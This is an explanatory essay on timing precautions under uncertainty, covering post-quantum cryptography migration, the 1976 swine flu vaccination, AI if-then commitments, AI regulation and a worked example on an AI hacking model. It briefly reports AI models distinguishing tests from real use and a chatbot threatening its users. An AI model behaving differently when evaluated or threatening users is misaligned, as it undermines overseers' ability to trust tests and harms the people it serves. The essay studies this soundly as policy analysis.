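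### Lead time and the race to replace encryption

Even a government that expects to learn a lot by waiting has to leave enough time to act on what it learns. If a flood is ten years away and a sea wall takes eight years to build (its lead time), the government can wait two years at most. Lead times for protective measures are often long and hard to predict, and computer security is an unusually clear example.

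Most websites and banks protect their data with RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. These encryption methods rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any reasonable time, but that a large quantum computer could. Nobody has built such a computer yet. Cryptographers have already designed replacement methods, known as post-quantum cryptography.

Waiting until a quantum computer exists would be a mistake, because spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years for which the information must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until somebody can break the old kind. There is a problem if

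x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years (x), needs 7 years to replace its encryption (y), and expects a quantum computer in 12 years (z). Because x + y exceeds z by 5 years, anything the hospital sends from year 2 until it finishes the replacement in year 7 could be read before its 10 years are up. A record sent in year 3, for example, must stay secret until year 13, but a spy who saved a copy could read it in year 12. To avoid those five years of exposure, the hospital would have had to start five years ago. If it waits two more years to see how quantum computing develops, the exposure grows to seven years.

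The estimate of y is easy to get wrong. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, compares the move to new encryption with the adoption of DNSSEC, which protects the internet's address system against forgery. American federal agencies had until December 2009 to adopt DNSSEC, and almost seventeen years later some federal domains still haven't. Official timetables for the new encryption allow for such delays. Britain's cybersecurity agency wants organisations with the most important systems to finish the priority work by the start of 2031. In October 2026 the American standards agency, NIST, published a plan to phase out RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2030 (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*) and ban them after 2035 (EconoTimes, 2026, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*).

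A month later, on 30 November, Anthropic published a new way for a quantum computer to attack some lattice problems. The replacements, NIST's main post-quantum standards, hide secrets in lattices, which are grids in hundreds of dimensions that are very hard to search without a key. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), the company said the result had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice the standards use.

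Twenty-one cryptographers, who call themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group, assessed the attack in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that against NIST's standards it needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with more than 300 digits, would be nowhere near enough to break the smallest versions. Because of the attack, though, enlarging the standards in one particular way would improve security against quantum computers much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The group expects people to improve the attack soon, but can't yet tell whether those improvements will threaten the standards.

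The group advised companies not to wait until experts are sure about the replacements, because companies that wait would be relying on older systems that a quantum computer could break far more easily. It suggested two ways to limit the harm from a wrong choice. The first is a hybrid, which combines methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If, hypothetically, the old method had a 10% chance of failing and the new one 5%, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.5%. However, a general advance in mathematics might weaken both at once. The second way is to build systems in which engineers can quickly swap one method for another.

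NIST took a similar view on 3 December, saying it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and telling organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch to them, starting with the riskiest systems (NIST, 2026). According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods, only five weeks after publishing the previous one.

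The hurry had another cause besides the lattice paper. The day before, the NSA, America's electronic intelligence agency, and two other government bodies had announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but still wanted a quick upgrade. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that the post-quantum standards didn't share them (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies now plan to replace their encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

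A low chance of immediate harm is compatible with a strong recommendation to hurry because of lead time. If the weaknesses cut the hospital's z from 12 years to 4, even records it sent up to six years ago would be exposed. The hospital can do nothing about records a spy has already copied, so it can only shorten y to protect the records it hasn't sent yet.

The government and the AI companies haven't said which methods are weak, so others have tried to work it out. Soghoian reports that the head of Cloudflare, an internet security company that had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier said he had heard from a reliable source that P-256, a widely used 256-bit elliptic curve, was broken, though he added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used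 encryption software, suspects the popular 256-bit elliptic curves because of the wording of the NSA's advice. Hurst doubts that the wording reveals so much, since the agency's older guidance already preferred larger curves. But he and Valsorda agree on what organisations should do next. If one of them put the probability that the 256-bit curves are weak at 80% and the other at 20%, and replacing them were worthwhile at any probability above 5%, they would have no reason to settle the argument first.

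Shortening y costs money and carries risks. Soghoian worries about a repeat of the year 2000 repairs without the years of planning and testing, and points out that a rushed change can take important systems down. An organisation that starts early can replace equipment as it wears out, which lowers the cost of acting and therefore the threshold. If it waits five years and the work becomes an emergency, the threshold may be much higher.

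### Tiny probabilities, lost credibility and guesswork

Critics of the cost–loss rule point out that a large enough possible loss seems to justify spending money on anything. Suppose a stranger claims that a secret device will kill everyone on Earth unless the government pays to disarm it. An official puts the probability at one in a billion. At $10 million a life, 8 billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, and a billionth of that is $80 million. Under the rule, the government should pay the stranger up to $80 million.

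The official has several good replies. Anyone can invent such a claim, so the stranger would probably say the same thing if there were no device, and the claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The chance that paying would cause a disaster, perhaps by funding the stranger's next device, could easily be just as large. The $80 million would also save more lives elsewhere. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving 8 billion people saves 8 lives on average. Good malaria programmes save a life for about $5,000, so the same money would save around 16,000 lives. Passing the cost–loss test is not enough when a budget is limited and other precautions pass it by more.

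A government that ignores every danger below some cut-off, such as a probability of one in 100,000, could ignore a thousand separate dangers of about that size and so accept roughly a 1% chance that at least one of them happens. Philosophers have not found a cut-off that avoids this problem without also requiring governments to take seriously a stranger's unsupported claim about enormous stakes. In practice, an official can ask for evidence that would be less likely if the claim were false, and compare the cost of acting with the cost of other ways to save lives.

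None of this is a reason to ignore a 1% or 2% risk. Most homeowners insure against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. A reader of Grace's post described the opposite mistake as a reversal of Pascal's wager, in which people refuse to prevent a catastrophe until they are more than 99.9% sure that it will happen. (Pascal argued that a chance of infinite reward made it worth betting on God.)

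A better objection is that 99 false alarms do harm beyond the expense of responding to them. Staff start to ignore alarms (the cry-wolf effect), and the institution that raised them loses credibility. The rule can include this harm if someone estimates it in money. Suppose each false alarm makes the retailer's staff slightly slower, adding £15,000 to the expected damage from later attacks. The retailer now loses £45,000 each time it patches unnecessarily, and its threshold rises from 1% to about 1.5%. It can tolerate 66 false alarms for each real attack, down from 99. The £15,000 is a guess, but the retailer could improve on it by checking whether its staff respond more slowly after a run of false alarms.

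The people who raise an alarm and the people who respond to it may also have different thresholds for acting. A shepherd with a hundred sheep might reasonably want help at a 1% chance of a wolf, while neighbours who have no sheep and would lose a night's sleep might want at least 10%. If the shepherd calls them out at 1% every time, they will soon stop coming, even if every estimate was honest. Grace thinks the remedy is to keep detailed records of people's predictions and score them properly, instead of denouncing everyone who warned of a wolf that didn't appear. That would help the neighbours decide whom to believe, but the shepherd may still have to pay them to come.

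C, L and p may still all be guesses, and the guesses can be very bad, like the forecasts that year 2000 repairs would keep getting more expensive. People also have reasons to slant them. A company that dislikes a rule will probably overestimate its cost, and a campaigner for it will probably overestimate the harm it prevents.

Rough estimates are often good enough, because the decision depends only on whether p is above or below the threshold, C/L. If an official thinks that C/L is between 0.2% and 1% and that p is between 3% and 20%, the precaution is worth taking anywhere in those ranges. If C/L is between 30% and 60% and the range for p is the same, it is never worth taking. Estimating the threshold before the probability keeps people from adjusting the probability to get the answer they want. Opponents of a precaution can then say whether they think p is below the threshold or dispute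 the costs.

When the ranges overlap, the official can't tell whether to act, and better information is worth paying for. In the £8 billion example above, a test that settled the question within a year in which waiting was safe was worth £0.8 billion. Refusing to spend £10 million on it would be a much clearer mistake for a ministry than misjudging the rule.

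## Choosing a response that can be expanded or reversed

The cost–loss rule tests one precaution at a time. An official who considers only one precaution will choose between taking it and doing nothing, although most warnings allow several responses of very different sizes.

Suppose an engineer warns a council that a crack in a road bridge may be growing, and puts the chance of a collapse within a year at 5%. The table lists the council's options roughly in order of cost. (The prices are made up.)

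| Response | What the council does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Fits sensors to the crack | £20,000 |
| Prepare | Buys steel props and plans a diversion | £200,000 |
| Set a trigger | Promises to close the bridge if the crack passes 5 mm | Nothing unless the crack grows |
| Restrict | Keeps lorries off for a year | £500,000 |
| Ban | Closes the bridge for a year | £10 million |

If a collapse would cost £40 million, a 5% chance of one costs the council £2 million on average. Closing the bridge costs five times as much, so the council should leave it open. Keeping lorries off is worthwhile if it removes more than a quarter of the danger. The sensors don't strengthen the bridge, but they are worth fitting if their readings have a reasonable chance of changing what the council does next.

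Cheap steps also make expensive ones quicker to take. A council that already owns the props can install them in a day, so it can wait longer for the sensor readings. Most cheap steps are also easy to undo. The council can let lorries back next week if the crack stops growing, but a year's closure would put some of the shops that depend on the traffic out of business.

In 1976 the American government had a similar range of options for dealing with a flu virus, and it chose one of the largest.

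### The 1976 swine flu programme

In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, came down with flu. Harvey Fineberg, who later studied the episode for the government, told WNYC Studios that one soldier left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. In February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that some of the soldiers had a swine flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic.

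Blood tests suggested that the virus had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits. The illness was mild apart from one or two deaths, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by the official who then ran the national institute for infectious diseases. Nobody found a case in the surrounding towns.

The CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Vaccine makers, who grew flu virus in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the next winter's supply. They normally slaughtered the roosters at that point and then couldn't restart production for several months. The advisers therefore had a rare chance to make a vaccine before a pandemic arrived, but they had to act quickly. One adviser wanted to store the vaccine until it was needed, but the committee recommended vaccinating people.

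David Sencer, the CDC's director, and Donald Millar, who ran the vaccination programme, write in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that the CDC gave its parent department four options. The government could leave flu vaccine to the market, vaccinate the whole population, buy vaccine only for groups it already looked after, such as soldiers and Medicare patients, or run a programme without the states. Sencer recommended vaccinating everyone, arguing that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. President Ford accepted the recommendation after meeting with the experts, and Congress provided $137 million.

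Children didn't respond to a single dose of the vaccine, and the manufacturers refused to release it unless the government protected them against claims for side effects. In August several men died after an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. The cause was not flu, but Congress passed the liability law within a week. When vaccination began in the autumn, three elderly people died after being vaccinated at the same clinic. Investigators found no sign that the vaccine had caused the deaths, but they still dominated the news.

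The programme still vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks, roughly a fifth of the population. Then the CDC's monitoring picked up cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and sometimes death. Some people develop it every year, so epidemiologists argued over whether there were more cases than usual, and most concluded there were. Swine flu had still not spread, and officials halted the programme on 16 December.

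Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues at the CDC later counted 532 people who developed the syndrome soon after vaccination, 32 of whom died. Their 1979 study in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* estimated the extra risk at slightly less than one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or about 450 cases in all. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer.

### Two decisions with one deadline

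Califano asked Fineberg and Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, to work out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) argue that officials had treated two decisions as one. Because of the roosters, the government had about two weeks to decide whether to make the vaccine. It could have waited months to decide whether to vaccinate anyone, but Sencer's memo put both decisions under the same deadline. He could instead have started production at once and named a trigger for vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

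The officials had also never said what evidence would change their minds. In their chapter *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg note that one of the advisers, Russell Alexander, had asked which findings would lead the government to change course, and to what, but the committee did not answer. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, also refused to give a numerical probability of a pandemic because they thought it unscientific. In July, with no new cases, Cooper could still tell Ford that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. That had been equally true in March, so Ford had no reason to reconsider.

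A numerical estimate would have let officials revise the risk as evidence came in. If they had put the chance of a pandemic at 2% in March, and thought that if one was coming, it had a 90% chance of appearing somewhere by October, seven months without any sign of one would have lowered their estimate to 0.2%.

To see whether that should have changed the decision, we can use the rate of side effects Schonberger measured, at which vaccinating 200 million people would cause about 2,000 cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome and 120 deaths. If vaccinating before an outbreak, instead of rushing to do it afterwards, would save 20,000 lives in a pandemic (a made-up figure), then vaccinating early would on average prevent more deaths than it causes when the chance of a pandemic is above 120/20,000, or 0.6%. On these figures, the government should have vaccinated at March's 2% but kept the vaccine in storage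 at October's 0.2%. Nobody knew about the side effect in March, which was another reason not to decide then.

Sencer and Millar defend the decision by arguing that flu would have spread faster than anyone could vaccinate against it. Sencer had lost his job over the programme, but their argument is serious. State officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated everyone within two months of a new outbreak. The real programme, after six months of preparation, reached a fifth of the population in ten weeks. People would probably have queued faster during an epidemic, but perhaps not five times faster. If waiting would have led to 80,000 deaths instead of 20,000, the threshold falls to 0.15%, and vaccinating in October would have been just about right. Whether a trigger is safe depends on how quickly the response can follow it, which officials could have tested with a rehearsal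 that summer.

They could also have written down the plan's assumptions that one dose would be enough, that nobody would need a liability law, and that vaccination would take three months. A senior official in the health service told Neustadt and Fineberg that a day spent imagining everything that could go wrong would have caught many of the problems.

Publicity made the programme harder to reverse. Ford had announced it himself, and photographers had photographed him getting his injection. Sencer and Millar later considered this a mistake, because a programme closely associated with the president is harder to change or stop.

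### Triggers for AI models

Officials dealing with AI face the evidence dilemma described in the first section, since acting early and waiting for proof both carry risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that testing models before release has become less reliable because models can more often distinguish tests from real use.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, addresses the dilemma by dividing risks into two groups. Researchers work now on protections against some severe harms, because conclusive evidence would come too late. They defer other risks until the relevant abilities are closer, when the worry may turn out to be unfounded or a better remedy may be available. Deferral works only if safety research speeds up in the meantime. Otherwise, researchers may recognize a deferred danger as it approaches but have no protection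 ready.

An if-then commitment sets out in advance what will trigger a response and what that response will be. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise. The model crosses the line if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer may then release it only in a form that wouldn't give the advice even to a determined user. The developer must also secure the model's weights, the numbers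 learned in training, well enough that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them.

Testing for that ability directly would mean asking volunteers to make weapons, so developers use easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails these is unlikely to be a good coach, but one that passes may still be little help in a laboratory, as the trial with 153 novices showed. The tests are therefore better at showing that a model lacks the ability than that it has it, and Karnofsky suggests acting when a model nears the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

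People who disagree about the danger can agree on such a commitment without settling their argument. Suppose the tests cost £2 million and the protections £100 million. A sceptic who thinks there is a 2% chance that a model will cross the line expects to spend £4 million on average. A worried colleague who puts the chance at 60% expects to spend £62 million on average and thinks the protection is worth it.

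In 2025, twelve companies published or updated policies of roughly this kind. Several added safeguards to new models that year because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help novices make weapons. That was a sensible use of a trigger, since the companies acted without waiting for proof and could relax the safeguards later. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most of these policies set no numerical limits on risk, as aviation and nuclear power do, and that outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow them.

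The promises proved weakest where keeping them would have hurt firms most. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023 and presented it as a commitment not to train or release dangerous models without adequate protections. In February 2026 it dropped the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company feared less careful rivals would overtake it if it paused alone. It also argued that a company that must buy expensive protections or stop work once a model crosses a threshold has an incentive not to declare the threshold crossed. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public risk reports. Williams and Freund think these partly make up for the change, although the company still largely assesses itself.

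Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had wanted such policies to make companies work urgently on safety, which they could do without being unbreakable, as long as breaking them was embarrassing. A reader replied in the comments that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky may be right that the policy made the company work harder, but the reader is right that outsiders couldn't rely on it. An official should treat a company's own trigger as a description of what it currently intends. If the response has to happen even when it is expensive, the trigger belongs in a law or a contract that the company can't rewrite.

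Adding a trigger afterwards is also hard. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines the conditions someone might have written in 2020 for pausing AI development, such as a model that appears to deceive people. It argues that models have now met or nearly met all of them, so companies should pause. But the author chose the conditions after seeing what models had done, and a sceptic could just as easily write a 2020 list of conditions that models have not met.

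### Asking for evidence and paying for it

Many opponents of new AI laws say they want policy to rest on evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that this demand can become a way to delay, because companies hold much of the evidence. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft released a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause.

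For decades, tobacco companies demanded more proof that smoking was harmful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes how they confirmed the harm in their own research while publicly calling for more studies and lobbying against strong warnings on cigarette packets. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

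A company that wants delay and an economist who honestly doubts the danger will both ask for more evidence about AI. The tobacco history therefore doesn't show that everyone who asks is stalling, and an official can learn almost nothing from the request itself. The official can learn more by asking whether they would support a rule that produces the evidence, since the economist has no reason to oppose one.

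Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by making them register large models, report incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to hurry with process rules. They list 15 process measures, of which, by their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and Britain one, its AI Security Institute.

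Opponents of reporting rules reply that the paperwork is a burden and that such rules lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if the reports persuade lawmakers to go further, lawmakers will be acting on evidence, as they should. Their case is weaker for small firms, which have fewer people to fill in the forms. Reports also help only if a government employs people who can understand them, and collecting reports for years without deciding anything is another form of delay.

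The two sides agree more than they seem to. Transformer, a news site about AI, noted that a prominent call for evidence-based policy included a request for a blueprint matching possible conditions to responses, which is very similar to an if-then commitment. Several of the people behind that call later wrote the California report of June 2025, which recommends whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and incident reporting, all of which are on Casper and colleagues' list.

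The California report also counts simulations and comparisons with past cases as evidence, along with harm that has already happened, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. It uses the early internet to show how delay can make problems harder to fix. Engineers built the first networks for a small group of trusted users, and in 1988 a student's program spread to between 5% and 10% of all connected machines in a day. By the time the internet had become commercial, its weaknesses were very hard to remove. Since the report, California has passed SB 53, a law that requires companies to be open about their safety policies and to report incidents. It is too early to say whether the law has reduced any risk.

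### How to recognise a reasoned delay

An official's written plan should give the reasons for waiting and for thinking the response could still be ready in time. It should also name the trigger that would end the wait, who is paying to find out whether that trigger is getting closer, and a date for reviewing the question even if nothing has happened by then.

Other delays show signs of being unjustified. The official may call for more evidence without saying which evidence, or may never have asked the company that holds it. The reason for waiting may apply just as well next year. Sometimes only the disaster itself would end the delay. Or the official may postpone a scheduled review even though nobody has learned anything new.

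The EU's recent delay meets some of these tests. Its AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, that were due to start in August 2026. An amendment moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. The main reason was specific: the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply weren't ready. The European Commission had first proposed that the duties start a set time after it confirmed that the standards were available, and no later than the new dates. The final law kept only the dates.

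Waiting 16 months is easier to defend for this kind of harm than for a catastrophe. Some applicants will be unfairly rejected in the meantime, but regulators can still correct the software afterwards. The timing was poor, though, because the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would have started. Firms that had prepared on time had already spent money that firms betting on a delay had saved. If the standards are late again in 2027, fewer firms will prepare.

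The White House accord of September 2026 is mainly a measuring step. According to Reuters in December, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines are close, and the companies are paying for the work. But the auditors will start before the standards are final, and the reported terms don't include a response to alarming findings. The commitments are also voluntary, and companies have kept earlier voluntary promises about AI unevenly. The government could fix part of this in January by publishing a short list of possible findings and the response to each, before anyone knows which company the list would embarrass.

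Britain's plan has the longest wait. *Business Quarter* reported in December 2026 that Burnham had indicated the international agreement he is seeking should come before a British AI bill. A committee of MPs had called for a bill in September. There is a case for seeking the agreement first, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and a British law would have limited power over them. The government is also funding research through the AI Security Institute. But it has announced no trigger that would bring the bill forward. If ministers wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027 and the talks fail, they will still have to draft a bill and get it through Parliament, so a law might not take effect until 2029.

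Ministers could shorten that by separating the decisions that Sencer joined together. They could draft the bill now, which costs little and commits them to nothing. Parliament could even pass it before the main powers take effect, since British Acts often let ministers bring sections into force later. The government could then name the events that would bring those powers into force, such as the talks failing or the Institute finding a particular ability in a model that anyone can download.

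## Worked example: AI and cyberattacks in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release it to the public. No major developer had held back a model as too dangerous since OpenAI did so with GPT-2. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers hadn't known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to fix their systems before others had models as good.

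Banks and governments had to decide quickly how seriously to take the warning. This example considers how a British bank and the British government might each have assessed it at the end of April, using only the information available then.

### Two claims in one announcement

Anthropic said that models like Mythos could make cyberattacks "much more frequent and destructive", and that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. It explained that AI cuts the cost, effort and skill needed to break into a system, and it called for immediate action. But it gave no probabilities, and no dates beyond saying that it would not be long before others had such capabilities. An official who wants to judge the warning's accuracy later has to supply both, and has to assess an increase in ordinary attacks separately from a disaster, because they are very different events.

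| Part | More attacks | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Successful cyberattacks become much more common | An attack that relied on AI kills many people or stops an essential service |
| Size | At least 50% above the 2025 rate in most rich countries | 1,000 deaths, or a million people without power, water or payments for a week |
| Date | By the end of 2026 | By the end of 2026 |
| Mechanism | AI does work that criminals lacked the skill or time to do | The same, against the systems that run essential services |
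| Action | Repair flaws faster | Prepare to run essential services without computers |

Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, seems to have separated the claims in much the same way. In Sky News' *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*, he told organisations to improve their defences with "10 times urgency". He also said he did not currently consider AI a national security threat, because the new models were exposing more weaknesses but not finding new kinds of attack.

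### Thirty-five years of waiting for a cyber Pearl Harbor

Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, has studied predictions of cyber disaster for more than fifteen years. In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, a 2019 study, he and Michael Middleton traced the title phrase through American debate from 1991 to 2016. Throughout that time it meant roughly the same thing, an attack on critical infrastructure with catastrophic physical effects, and people always expected the attack soon. Government officials did the most to spread the idea, but they were often vague about who would attack and offered little evidence. Journalists repeated their claims uncritically.

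Lawson and Middleton argue in C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019) that the warnings also did harm. Constant worry about doomsday, they say, made it harder to see real threats such as Russia's operations against the 2016 presidential election, which looked nothing like Pearl Harbor. James Lewis, who ran the technology programme at the think tank CSIS, recalls in CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020) that one of the first of these warnings, a report from the 1990s, was written by someone who later admitted he had hoped to scare people into action.

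The worst cyberattacks so far were probably WannaCry and NotPetya, which North Korea and Russia launched within six weeks of each other in 2017. *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?* (Martin, 2025) puts the damage at more than $10 billion and calls it "not truly catastrophic". Ciaran Martin ran the National Cyber Security Centre before Horne and is now at Oxford.

It makes more sense to count years than warnings, because dozens of officials repeating one prediction are not independent cases. After 35 years without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule puts the chance of one at 1 in 37, or 2.7%, in the next year, and at about 2% in the remaining eight months of 2026. These estimates are probably too high, since the rule gives at least the same chance to any event, however implausible, that has not happened in 35 years. A sceptic might start at a fifth of the 2% estimate, or 0.4%.

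The record is a good guide only if the conditions that kept those years quiet still hold. Martin gives three. People rarely trust human safety entirely to computers, so when Britain's air traffic control system failed in August 2023, the planes in the air all landed safely. Only a few governments have had the skill for the most destructive attacks, and they think hard before using it. And the tools that help attackers also help defenders. In 2025 he thought the first condition was up to us and the third was essential to preserve, but he called the second the "most worrying and fraying". Lewis's 2020 argument also relied on most actors lacking the skill. If AI supplies it, years that were quiet because few people had it are weaker evidence about the next one, so anyone using the sceptic's 0.4% has reason to check whether 2% would change the decision.

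This history doesn't bear on the other claim. The people who warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor were predicting one enormous event, and ordinary cybercrime flourished in the meantime. Anthropic guesses that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. Nobody has a base rate for a 50% jump in that cost within eight months, so the official has to guess too. Slow institutions don't hold criminals back, which is a reason for a high prior, but defenders had the best tool in April, so 25% seems fair.

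### Whose word to take

Most of Anthropic's evidence was hard to check. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) withheld their details in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Anthropic did provide some partial checks. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, though Anthropic was paying the contractors. The company also published digital fingerprints of some of the secret reports, so that nobody could change them undetected before their release. The flaws that developers had already fixed were better evidence because anyone could examine them. One had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

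Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had tested AI on hacking since 2023 and had no product to sell, provided the independent replication. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours to complete. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

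However, nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real one. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but AISI couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Martin compared the test to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

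Many people thought Anthropic's warnings about Claude Mythos were advertising. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, called them "fear-based marketing" (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). The computer scientist Cal Newport wanted people to discount AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone had verified them (Newport, *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*).

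One way to test the charge is to ask what the warning cost Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) argues that the company was losing billions in revenue by keeping the model back. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the model may not have been ready, and that frightening claims would help a company that was about to sell shares. Outsiders couldn't tell which was true. Anthropic also promised its partners $100 million of free use, but that doesn't settle the question, because it would charge them afterwards and companies often use free samples to win customers.

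But an official didn't have to decide what Anthropic's motives were, because AISI checked the central claim about capability within about ten days. Newport's rule was good on 7 April, and the verification he asked for was available by the end of the month. It covered only part of what Anthropic had said, so an official could still discount the rest.

More generally, Martin told Scientific American, it is rare for any organisation "to suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". A firm that sells security software, or a bank's head of security who wants a larger budget, would have sounded worried about Mythos whether or not it was dangerous. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology agreed that such people had a rational incentive to point out the worst consequences, even if they privately expected only a fraction of them to happen. Their alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio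 near 1. This doesn't make the danger any smaller or cast doubt on AISI's measurements.

Swire also reported that a large fraction of cybersecurity professors thought Mythos was "pretty much more of the same". But AISI had just described AI's cybersecurity abilities as already improving rapidly. If more of the same meant that hacking would keep getting easier every few months, the professors' view was a reason to expect more attacks.

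Suppose that evidence this strong would turn up in 90% of years when AI was about to cause a surge in attacks, and in 30% of years when it wasn't, a likelihood ratio of 3. The ratio for a catastrophe is lower, because the same evidence would also turn up before a surge that wasn't catastrophic. With a 25% chance of a surge, it would appear in about 45% of years without a catastrophe and 90% of years with one, a ratio of about 2.

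| Claim | Prior | Likelihood ratio | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attacks | 25% | 3 | 50% |
| Catastrophe | 2% | 2 | 4% |
| Catastrophe, for the sceptic | 0.4% | 2 | 0.8% |

### What each institution should have paid for

The bank needs to know its own chance of a serious breach. Suppose that chance is normally 4% over the rest of the year and would double if attacks surged. With a 50% chance of a surge, the bank's overall chance of a breach is 6%. A breach would cost it £200 million. The government cares most about the catastrophe, which would cost Britain £50 billion. All the sums of money here are made up. In the table, each of the bank's measures prevents a share of the loss that remains after the measures above it.

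| Who | Response | Cost | Loss it prevents | Threshold | Chance of harm | Worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Repair known flaws faster and limit who has access to what | £3 million | £100 million | 3% | 6% | Yes |
| Bank | Keep a repair team on duty at all hours | £2.5 million | £50 million | 5% | 6% | Yes |
| Bank | Replace every old system by December | £60 million | £50 million | Over 100% | 6% | No |
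| Government | Test new models and advise firms | £10 million | £5 billion | 0.2% | 4% | Yes |
| Government | Rehearse running power, water and payments by hand | £300 million | £20 billion | 1.5% | 4% | Yes |
| Government | Order essential services off the internet | £10 billion | £25 billion | 40% | 4% | No |

The first measure is worth paying for at the bank's usual 4%, so the bank should have adopted it before the Mythos announcement. Even a director who thought the announcement was pure marketing should have voted for it. The warning matters only for the second measure, which is worthwhile at 6% but not at 4%.

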